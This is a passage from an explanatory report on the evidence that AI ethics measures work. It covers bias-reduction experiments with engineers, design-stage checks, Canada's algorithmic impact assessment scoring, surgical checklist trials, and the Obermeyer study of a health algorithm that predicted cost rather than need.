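The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not bias. Bias here means that the predictions for a group are too high or too low on average, while variance means that they are scattered around that average. For predictions of the same person's score, the two combine as follows:

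average squared error = bias² + variance.

To illustrate a pure reduction in variance with invented numbers, suppose a woman's true score is 270 and three engineers each predict it.

| | Predictions | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 230, 250, 270 | 250 | 400 | 267 | 667 |
| With a reminder | 245, 250, 255 | 250 | 400 | 17 | 417 |

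The error falls by more than a third, but the algorithms still underrate her by 20 points on average. She is better off if the employer uses the first engineer's algorithm and worse off if it uses the third's. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked, even though women as a group would be at the same disadvantage as before.

Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the resulting algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The success of the minority is hard to interpret, because engineers who can follow a paper on sampling corrections may be better at the job anyway. Only the offer of guidance was randomly assigned, and offering it had disappointing results.

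Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that algorithms were less biased when they were written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias. However, two men's prediction errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's were, so averaging a man's algorithm with a woman's improved the predictions.

This experiment provides good evidence at the third level, because the systems themselves changed and there was a control group for comparison. It doesn't reach the fourth level, since no employer used the algorithms to hire anyone. The four-page summary also doesn't give the size of the reminder's effect. The incentives favoured correcting the bias, because the engineers earned grades or bonuses for accuracy on a representative sample. At the benefits office in the earlier example, a developer who tests the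 tool on old investigation files would get no such reward, because those files would share the bias of the training data. The office would probably do better to spend its money on investigating a random sample of claims than on a memo about fairness.

### Warnings at the moment of choice

Some newer experiments deliver the reminder while the developer is making the decision. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tracks data through a programmer's code and notifies the programmer when, for example, a model uses a protected characteristic such as race or a proxy for one. In an online experiment with 51 data scientists, the notifications nudged participants to leave out protected characteristics and reduce differences in model performance between groups.

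A smaller experiment, *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, gave 34 people ten minutes to build a model from American mortgage data. Some saw charts explaining the finished model and a notice whenever they selected a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. The others saw only performance figures. Those who saw the notices and charts included significantly fewer sensitive attributes.

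Both experiments offer third-level evidence that a well-timed warning can lead developers to change a model, at least in a short exercise. It is less clear whether the change would help borrowers. A lender's model can exclude race and still penalise the same people through their postcode, and removing race can make the disparity harder to measure. Neither experiment shows that developers keep heeding a warning after seeing it many times.

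Ethical arguments can also change decisions for the worse. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to see different arguments about AI fairness. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. The change in managers' decisions is third-level evidence, but rejecting the less biased option leaves job applicants or customers worse off.

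Developers now write reminders for AI systems as well. Many software projects include configuration files that instruct AI coding agents. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 of these files for statements matching the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the 8,893 projects. Statements about accountability usually required the agent to get a person's approval, and those about fairness concerned accessibility and translation. The statements mostly concerned developers and maintainers, and rarely society or the environment.

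The 39.4% probably overstates how often developers had ethics in mind, because the count includes instructions that are simply good engineering practice. The figure is also only first-level evidence, since nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers build such tests, and that developers use permission settings to enforce specific limits on what an agent can do. Experiments should be much easier to run on agents than on people, since a researcher can give the same task to thousands of copies of an agent, with and without the instruction.

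### Awareness has grown faster than support

Most research on how companies practise AI ethics consists of asking people about it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included controlled experiments, which is very few for a field that recommends so many tools and guidelines. The review is limited to studies with participants from industry, so it doesn't cover every relevant experiment, and the ACM study predates the period it covers.

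The studies suggest that awareness has grown. Before 2023, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In later studies, even people without a formal role in AI ethics could explain why it mattered. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence than comparing different samples, although people have also learned which answers interviewers expect.

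Principle lists may have contributed to practitioners' awareness. One of the reviewed studies, by Pant and colleagues, found that the Australian government's principles had shaped awareness among practitioners there. Company policies, public debate and data protection law also contributed, so the effect of the lists is hard to isolate. Awareness also ranks below all four levels of evidence that a system has improved, because a developer can know a principle well and still build the same product.

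Support for acting on this awareness has lagged. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave the work too little priority. Over 100 found that the available tools and policies were too abstract for the system at hand. These problems can turn a check into a formality. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some and used them to justify the model. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which can leave the bias in place. Some practitioners feared that their own procedures were becoming box-ticking exercises.

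Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries for *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* and found that familiarity with AI ethics principles depends heavily on a person's job. Product managers and requirements analysts knew most of the principles better than software testers and security specialists did. This is unfortunate because testers are among the people most likely to notice that a system treats some users badly.

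In the survey, Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most AI ethics principles, except for data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act. By contrast, Deng and colleagues conclude that European practitioners are consistently more aware of AI ethics, often because of EU regulation. The survey's comparison is more direct because everyone answered the same questions, but it recruited participants through a paid research platform and online forums, so neither region's sample is necessarily typical. Both sources are consistent with the simpler idea that people learn the principles they are legally required to follow.

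## The case for checking a system at several stages

Developers who know the principles well can still miss a fault by looking for it at the wrong time. The benefits office from the earlier example can't measure its ranking tool's error rates until it has built the tool. When it then tests the tool, it still can't measure how the tool will handle a benefit rule that doesn't exist yet.

| Stage | A fault at the benefits office | Why checks at other stages can miss it |
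|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool predicts which claims investigators would open, instead of which contain errors | Tests measure how well the tool hits its target, and it may hit this one very well |
| Data and training | The old files contain too many single parents' errors, because investigators looked harder at them | A model that copies the pattern scores well on the same files |
| Testing | The tool flags 15% of single parents' sound claims and 6% of other people's | Before this stage there are no rankings to compare |
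| Use | A new rule makes last year's warning signs useless | The rule did not exist when the office ran its tests |

The wrong target in the first row could still be discovered during use if enough claimants complained, but by then it would be harder to fix. At the design stage, the office only has to rewrite a page of its plan. After training, it has to relabel the files, retrain the model and test it again. After a year of use, the tool has also frozen payments on 741 sound claims, and a better model can't undo those six-week delays.

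Some faults cost about the same to fix at any stage. For example, lowering the number of claims the tool sends to investigators might take an afternoon. Early reviews also cost money on projects the office would have dropped anyway. The argument about cost is strongest for faults in the target or the data, because all later work depends on both.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that an AI company's own auditors should follow a product from the first proposal to the launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The paper objects that outside auditors usually arrive after release, when a system has already harmed people, but it accepts that some problems appear only then.

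Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, think that even this kind of audit comes "a moment too late". They want developers to reflect on values at every stage instead of waiting for an auditor. The criticism is a little unfair to Raji and colleagues, whose audit starts before there is a system to test. Burr and Leslie's proposal also relies heavily on reflection, but in the experiment with 400 engineers, a reminder about bias did little to reduce it.

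### How much three checks catch

Suppose that 100 faults could affect the benefits tool. A design review catches 50% of the faults it meets, testing catches 60% and monitoring catches 40%. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so a fault that slips past one is no more likely than any other to slip past the next, and that the office repairs everything they find. The design review leaves 50 faults, testing leaves 20 of those, and monitoring leaves 12:

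(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12.

The best of these checks would let 40 faults through on its own, while all three together let through 12. Monitoring catches eight faults, but only after they have harmed some claimants. The calculation also assumes that each check could catch any fault. The first two checks can't catch faults that arise only in use, and monitoring misses 60% of them.

Now suppose that the office acts on only 30% of findings, perhaps because the launch date is fixed and the auditors can only advise. The design review then removes 15% of faults instead of 50%, testing removes 18% and monitoring 12%:

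(1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of faults get through. If the office used only monitoring, the weakest of the three checks, but always acted on the results, 60% would get through. The 61% figure is optimistic because it assumes the office has a new chance to act each time a check finds the same fault. If managers who ignore a fault once always ignore it, 74% get through.

Adding more checks is a poor remedy for ignored findings. If the office acts on 30% of findings, it would need about 13 checks of this quality to match what three achieve when it fixes every problem they find. Checks with non-binding findings can identify problems more precisely than a list of principles, which helps managers who want to know what is wrong, but they have much the same weakness because managers can ignore them.

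### When every check makes the same mistake

The 12% figure depends heavily on the checks being independent, and in practice they often share data, methods and assumptions. If all three of the office's checks compare the tool with the old investigation files, they will tend to catch the same faults. In the worst case, testing catches 60 faults and the other two checks catch only faults among those 60, so 40 get through, as many as with testing alone.

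The problem is worse when the fault is in the files themselves. The design team sees more errors recorded for single parents and approves the plan. The testers find that the tool predicts the files accurately. The monitoring team counts the errors that investigators find, but the investigators still look harder at single parents. The tool would pass all three checks, and a fourth check of the same kind would only make the office more confident. A random sample of claims would help more, if investigators looked equally hard at everyone in it.

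The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019 show how this can happen even in a heavily regulated industry. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* describes the suspected cause, an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had both assumed that pilots would react in a certain way if MCAS misfired. The NTSB, the American air accident investigator, found that the crews, facing several alarms at once, did not react that way. The FAA's approval was supposed to be a separate check on Boeing's work, but it was unlikely to catch this error because the FAA had made the same assumption.

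The approval process also lacked independence. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel of aviation authorities concluded the FAA could not have assessed MCAS properly because it knew too little about the system and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it. The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to approve design changes on its behalf, and the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them, according to Insurance Journal (2019). These employees had the formal power that an advisory auditor lacks, but they worked for the company whose designs they approved.

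### What AI audits borrow from other industries

People who design AI audits favour aviation as a model, despite the 737 MAX crashes. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, and a limit of one failure per billion hours of use for critical aircraft systems. Later checks are still needed even when a system meets that limit. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, a system that just meets the limit has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in that time.

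One method they take from aviation is the design checklist. They warn against yes/no questions, which encourage people to tick boxes. Another is traceability, which means recording where each requirement came from and which part of the design meets it. This is harder for AI because developers often can't say where all of a large dataset came from or what a particular number inside a model does. They also borrow failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a product could fail, works out the consequences of each and decides how to prevent it. For the benefits tool, one entry might be "flags a sound claim", with six weeks without payments as the effect.

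Raji and colleagues borrow from medical devices the idea that the intended use should determine how strict the checks are. A tongue depressor needs much less scrutiny than a brain implant, and the same image-recognition algorithm needs much less for finding cats than for finding tumours. Device makers must also keep a design history file, which documents each stage of development and includes a risk assessment that they update as new risks appear. Raji and colleagues also draw on finance, where internal auditors have access to people and records across the company. An internal auditor of an AI system can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, while an outside auditor may see only the system's outputs.

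These practices are sensible to borrow, but aviation's safety record is weak evidence that they will work for AI. Manufacturers, airlines and governments built that record together over decades, so nobody can say how much of it is due to checklists or paperwork. The other industries also have enforcement. American law requires device makers to control their design process, and regulators had grounded the 737 MAX for almost seven months by the time the panel published its findings on the jet. A company that copies the documents but gives no one the power to stop a launch leaves out enforcement, which is harder to adopt.

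AI is also harder to check than aircraft. Developers change software quickly and often don't write down its requirements. A model combines its data sources, so changing one input can change its behaviour everywhere. At the benefits office, removing the data on household changes could introduce a new fault in the rankings of people with disabilities. The team would have to repeat the earlier tests after each repair, which makes checking at several stages more necessary and more expensive.

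### Surgical checklists: the pilot and the rollout

Surgery is a better test of the analogy because hospitals count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is also a small-scale version of checking by stages. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms 19 items aloud in total. The checks can't all happen at once, because the team needs to know about an allergy before it gives any drugs but can't do the final sponge count until the end.

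*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused these changes, this is evidence of the fourth level, and few safety measures this inexpensive have had such a large effect. Britain started a national programme within weeks.

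Ontario provided a much larger test, because the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

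The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't show that the checklist did nothing. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the study was large enough to show that a fall like the pilot's, where the death rate nearly halved, was very unlikely.

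### Why the results differed

One possible explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the work. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* casts doubt on such figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, although staff may have been more likely to skip it for patients already in danger.

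Completing more checks doesn't guarantee better results, however. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* describes a study of 965 patients in which training raised use of the checklist from 7.9% to 96.9%. Complications fell only from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, though a study of that size would miss a modest benefit.

A related checklist for childbirth has had larger trials. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised trials in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, with records of more than 160,000 births. Staff with the checklist followed 15 recommended practices 24 percentage points more often on average, but the researchers detected no difference in deaths across the full sample. Some of the largest gains were in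 taking temperatures, which is easy and may not save many lives by itself. Where and when observers were watching births, there were about 10 fewer stillbirths per 1,000. Perhaps staff used the checklist properly when someone was watching, but these facilities may also have differed from the rest.

The amount of support is another plausible explanation. Each pilot hospital had a local leader, backing from management and information about its own weak points. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. In Scotland, every hospital had local champions and received several years of support and monitoring, according to The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in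 surgical deaths there, with no similar improvement among other patients. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports a similar result in South Carolina. At 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the state's 44 other hospitals, it went from 3.50% to 3.71%. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison stronger than a before-and-after study. Still, hospitals that volunteer for a safety programme and finish it are probably improving in other ways too.

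The pilot may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. At one pilot hospital in a high-income country, staff already took all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. This figure didn't change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could something unrelated to the checklist. Across the four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, so Ontario's result is less surprising than the pilot's headline figures make it seem.

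A randomised trial in Norway found some evidence that the checklist helps. For *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced it to five surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff completed the whole checklist. Counting only those operations favours the checklist, but complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points when the researchers included every operation. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. With only five departments, the trial isn't conclusive, but together with the other studies it suggests that the checklist can reduce complications when staff use it properly. The evidence that it saves lives in well-run hospitals is weaker.

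If a government told every agency to report its completed AI checks, the result would probably be closer to Ontario's than to the pilot's. Most agencies would report completing close to 100% of the checks, and someone would have to inspect a sample to find out what had actually been done. AI audits are also likely to look better in small trials run by their designers than in ordinary use.

Few items on an AI audit checklist have evidence as good as that behind several items on the surgical checklist. Earlier studies had found, for example, that giving antibiotics at the right time cut surgical wound infections by between 33% and 88%, and in the pilot the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. Hospitals also usually know within a month whether a patient has died or developed an infection, while a benefits office may never learn which claimants it wrongly left without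 money unless it investigates.

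## Review at the design stage

The main check at the design stage is the impact assessment. EU law requires one for some high-risk systems, but Canada has a longer record. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied since April 2020 to new systems that make or support federal decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit. It requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

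### What the team has to write down

An assessment starts with the system's purpose. The benefits office from the earlier example might write that its tool will "find errors in claims". A careful assessor would ask whether that includes errors that leave claimants with too little money, because a tool that looks only for overpayments would have different effects.

The team then considers the people affected. Canadian departments answer questions about whether a system serves groups that already face discrimination, how it could affect people with disabilities, and whether its effects are reversible. The benefits office might call a six-week freeze reversible because it can pay the claimant later, but a late payment won't undo an eviction in week four.

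Next, the team chooses what the system will predict, often called the label. The benefits office's files record only the errors that investigators found, so the team should explain why those errors are a fair substitute for all errors, and for which people they might not be.

Documenting the data helps with this. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, mention standard descriptions of training datasets as a way to alert product managers and engineers to risks early. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests that departments record where their data came from, how they dealt with quality problems and what effect any remaining problems have. At the benefits office, this record would show that the old files are not a random sample of claims. Such a record is probably worth the effort, given how much biased data mattered in the experiment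 with 400 engineers, but the office would still have to correct the bias.

The team should also compare the tool with alternatives, such as a clearer application form, random checks or no tool at all. Canadian departments must give their reasons for automating, but no score on the questionnaire prohibits a system. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed defining some uses as unacceptable, such as police acting against people only because of a predicted crime score.

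Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the assessment. In Canada this is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that will use the system. That official is senior, but may also be the person who most wants the system.

### From answers to an impact level

In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps they take to reduce it. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including 55 for data, 52 for impact and only 8 for the type of decision. The answers about reducing risk can add up to 77 points.

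If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points (62 of 77), it can take 15% off its risk score. Otherwise, mitigation does not affect the result. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level and therefore the department's duties. The duties below come from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
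|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval before use | None | None | The department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

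Suppose the benefits office used this system and its tool scored 92 risk points. With 61 points for mitigation, the office gets no deduction:

92 / 169 ≈ 54%, which is Level III.

With 62 points, it gets the full deduction:

(0.85 × 92) / 169 ≈ 46%, which is Level II.

With one more point, perhaps for keeping better records of the tool's decisions, the office would not need a person to make every final decision or its top official's approval. Any scale with cut-offs produces borderline cases, but here the people who would benefit from a lower level also supply the answers.

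The problem is made worse by the instruction that a department should select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard that nobody can confirm, but on risk questions it gives a department a lower score for not having investigated. If the office has never looked into matters that account for 8 of its 92 points, it scores 84, or just under 50%, and falls to Level II without reducing any risk.

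The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a model that helps manage employment insurance work 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. That put it at Level I, so the department didn't have to consult an outside expert, notify the public or analyse how the model affected women and other groups. This may have been reasonable, but the rules didn't require anyone outside the department to confirm it. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire. Officials have revised the scoring over the years (World Privacy Forum, 2024), so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

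### Who checks the answers

At Level II and above, expert reviewers provide some protection against lenient self-scoring. They first compare the department's answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But the department selects the reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. A department that wrongly scores itself at Level I also avoids the review most likely to reveal the mistake.

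Timing is another weakness. The instructions tell departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The 2023 directive sets a deadline only for the final results, which departments must publish before use. A department could therefore choose a supplier, sign a contract and build the system before starting the questionnaire. By then it is likely to use the assessment to justify its decision, because changing course would mean admitting that it had wasted money.

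Early compliance looked poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, researchers later counted 18 published assessments. That is few for a national government, but we can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems needed an assessment. The directive doesn't cover systems that play no part in decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, or older systems that departments haven't significantly modified. Internal reviewers thought the rules were too narrow, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*.

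Officials have tried to close some of these gaps. The fourth review aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, and proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior accountability and better testing and monitoring among the changes made in June 2025. The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems, which drew on the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. A more complete register would let outsiders look for systems that lack a required assessment.

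All this is mostly evidence of the first level, that departments have carried out some assessments.

Outside inspection can reveal problems that an organisation's own paperwork leaves unresolved. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a system that uses facial recognition to verify identities online, and found gaps in the supplier's test reports that the responsible ministry had not addressed.

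### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, many use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

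The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, without using race, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most help. But the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases.

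The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the hospital was missing. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is a better measure of the gap than of what a new algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used information about patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the label was total cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled their share but left it well short of 46.5%.

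### Why an accuracy test would have passed it

Accuracy tests normally compare a system's predictions with the quantity it was built to predict. This algorithm was built to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients, so a tester comparing the two groups would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

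Better predictions would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would each cost $6,000 a year, so a perfect cost predictor would give them the same score even though the Black patient is sicker.

In statistical terms, the algorithm was well calibrated for costs. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* is the outcome, calibration across the two groups means that

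average *Y* for Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* for White patients with score *R*.

This was roughly true when *Y* was cost but false when it was health. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, had evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, but it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so its evaluation couldn't have revealed the problem.

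Human review after the prediction didn't help much either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of risk scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use this case to argue that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an organisation has chosen its objective. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives were considered and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. In their view, this would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice.

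A design review probably could not have been relied on to catch the fault in the health-care algorithm, which predicted patients' costs rather than their needs. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies were also predicting costs, so a reviewer from the same field might have accepted that choice. In 2024 Canadian officials proposed asking departments whether the variables behind a system's decisions could stand in for protected characteristics such as race. Even with that question, a developer could check every input to the algorithm and never consider whether cost was the right thing to predict. Documentation has the same limit, since a description of the cost data could be complete and accurate without mentioning that spending understates some patients' needs. A useful design review would have asked which patients get less care than they need.

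The case also shows that a later check can expose a bad label. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that was already in use, and they found the problem because they compared its scores with patients' health.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in this larger group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

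This is strong evidence of the second level, because the developer confirmed the finding on its own data. It also shows that the repair was possible without a new statistical technique. But when the study appeared, the developer and the researchers were still working on an improved version that they hoped to include in a future round of development. The 84% figure therefore applies to a trial version and doesn't establish that more Black patients received help.

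### Ethics review as a condition of funding

American universities have review boards that protect the people who take part in research, but under federal rules those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. An AI project with no human participants can therefore go ahead without any review. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute don't receive the money until they complete the review.

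Applicants write at least a page about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to other parts of the world. They must also propose principles for reducing those risks and explain how the principles affect their design. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Once the institute has chosen the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from a mixed panel read and comment on each one. The panel can ask for a written response or a meeting before it recommends funding.

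In one case, a team wanted to build AI tutors that would help teachers without replacing them. The panel asked how the design would ensure this, and the team committed to building systems that assume a teacher is in the room. The panel also worried that a tutor trained to keep students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. This is the same kind of fault as predicting cost instead of need, and the panel noticed it before the team had built anything. The team said solving this problem was one of the project's aims and promised to consult experts in educational equity.

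Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, describe its first 41 proposals. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised at least one issue the applicants had not mentioned. This is good evidence of the second level, although some of the issues may have been unimportant.

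Evidence that designs changed is weaker because it relies on researchers' accounts of their own work. Members of 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced their project's design. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change. One team studying well-being in buildings was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Another six interviewees expected the review to affect their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining interviewee said the panel's comments could have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

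Four out of 16 is the more informative result, because naming a change is harder than agreeing that a review had some influence. Even these changes might have happened without the review. The organisers had no record of the researchers' earlier views or plans, and a few interviewees had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. People outside the review and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which may have made it easier for interviewees to be critical. One researcher called the final round of questions "busy work" that was never going to change the design.

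By November 2024 the review had covered over 160 proposals and more than $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures count the concerns raised and do not show how much the projects changed as a result. In a better test, independent experts would compare research plans from before and after the review without knowing which was which, and do the same for projects that had no review. This test would still fall short of the fourth level, which would require following the finished systems into use.

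### Self-assessment and the power to refuse

Making the review compulsory seems to matter. Everyone in Stanford's survey was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if the funder required it. These may be the researchers who would never attend a voluntary ethics session.

A compulsory form is not enough by itself, because people often overlook the largest risks in their own work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks when they applied to a British funding body. Most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Stanford's applicants made a similar mistake in 14 of the 35 statements, which discussed matters that the ordinary review boards already cover, such as participants' consent.

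According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme filled in a checklist of ethical issues. Staff or independent experts then screened the proposals that were in line for funding, even if the applicant had ticked no boxes. By contrast, a Canadian department that scores its own system at Level I doesn't need an outside reviewer.

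A reviewer who finds a serious problem also needs some way to stop the project. Stanford's panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision. The panel supported all of the first 41 projects, although at least one panellist wanted to veto several of them. The discussions may have fixed the problems, or the panel may have been reluctant to block colleagues' work. In the remote-sensing project, for example, panellists objected that merely naming the possibility of malicious use "does not carry teeth", but they didn't require the researchers to reply.

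Of the 16 interviewees, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. Others worried that reviewers would block important research because of speculative harms. One doubted that the panel should have much authority as long as it faced no consequences for approving a project that later went wrong.

Canada's rules give a named person or body the power to refuse a system only at the top two levels. At Level III the department's most senior civil servant must approve the system, and at Level IV the Treasury Board must. In the benefits office's case, the single extra point for mitigation would allow the tool to go into use without anyone having to approve it.

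## Internal audits and the decision to release

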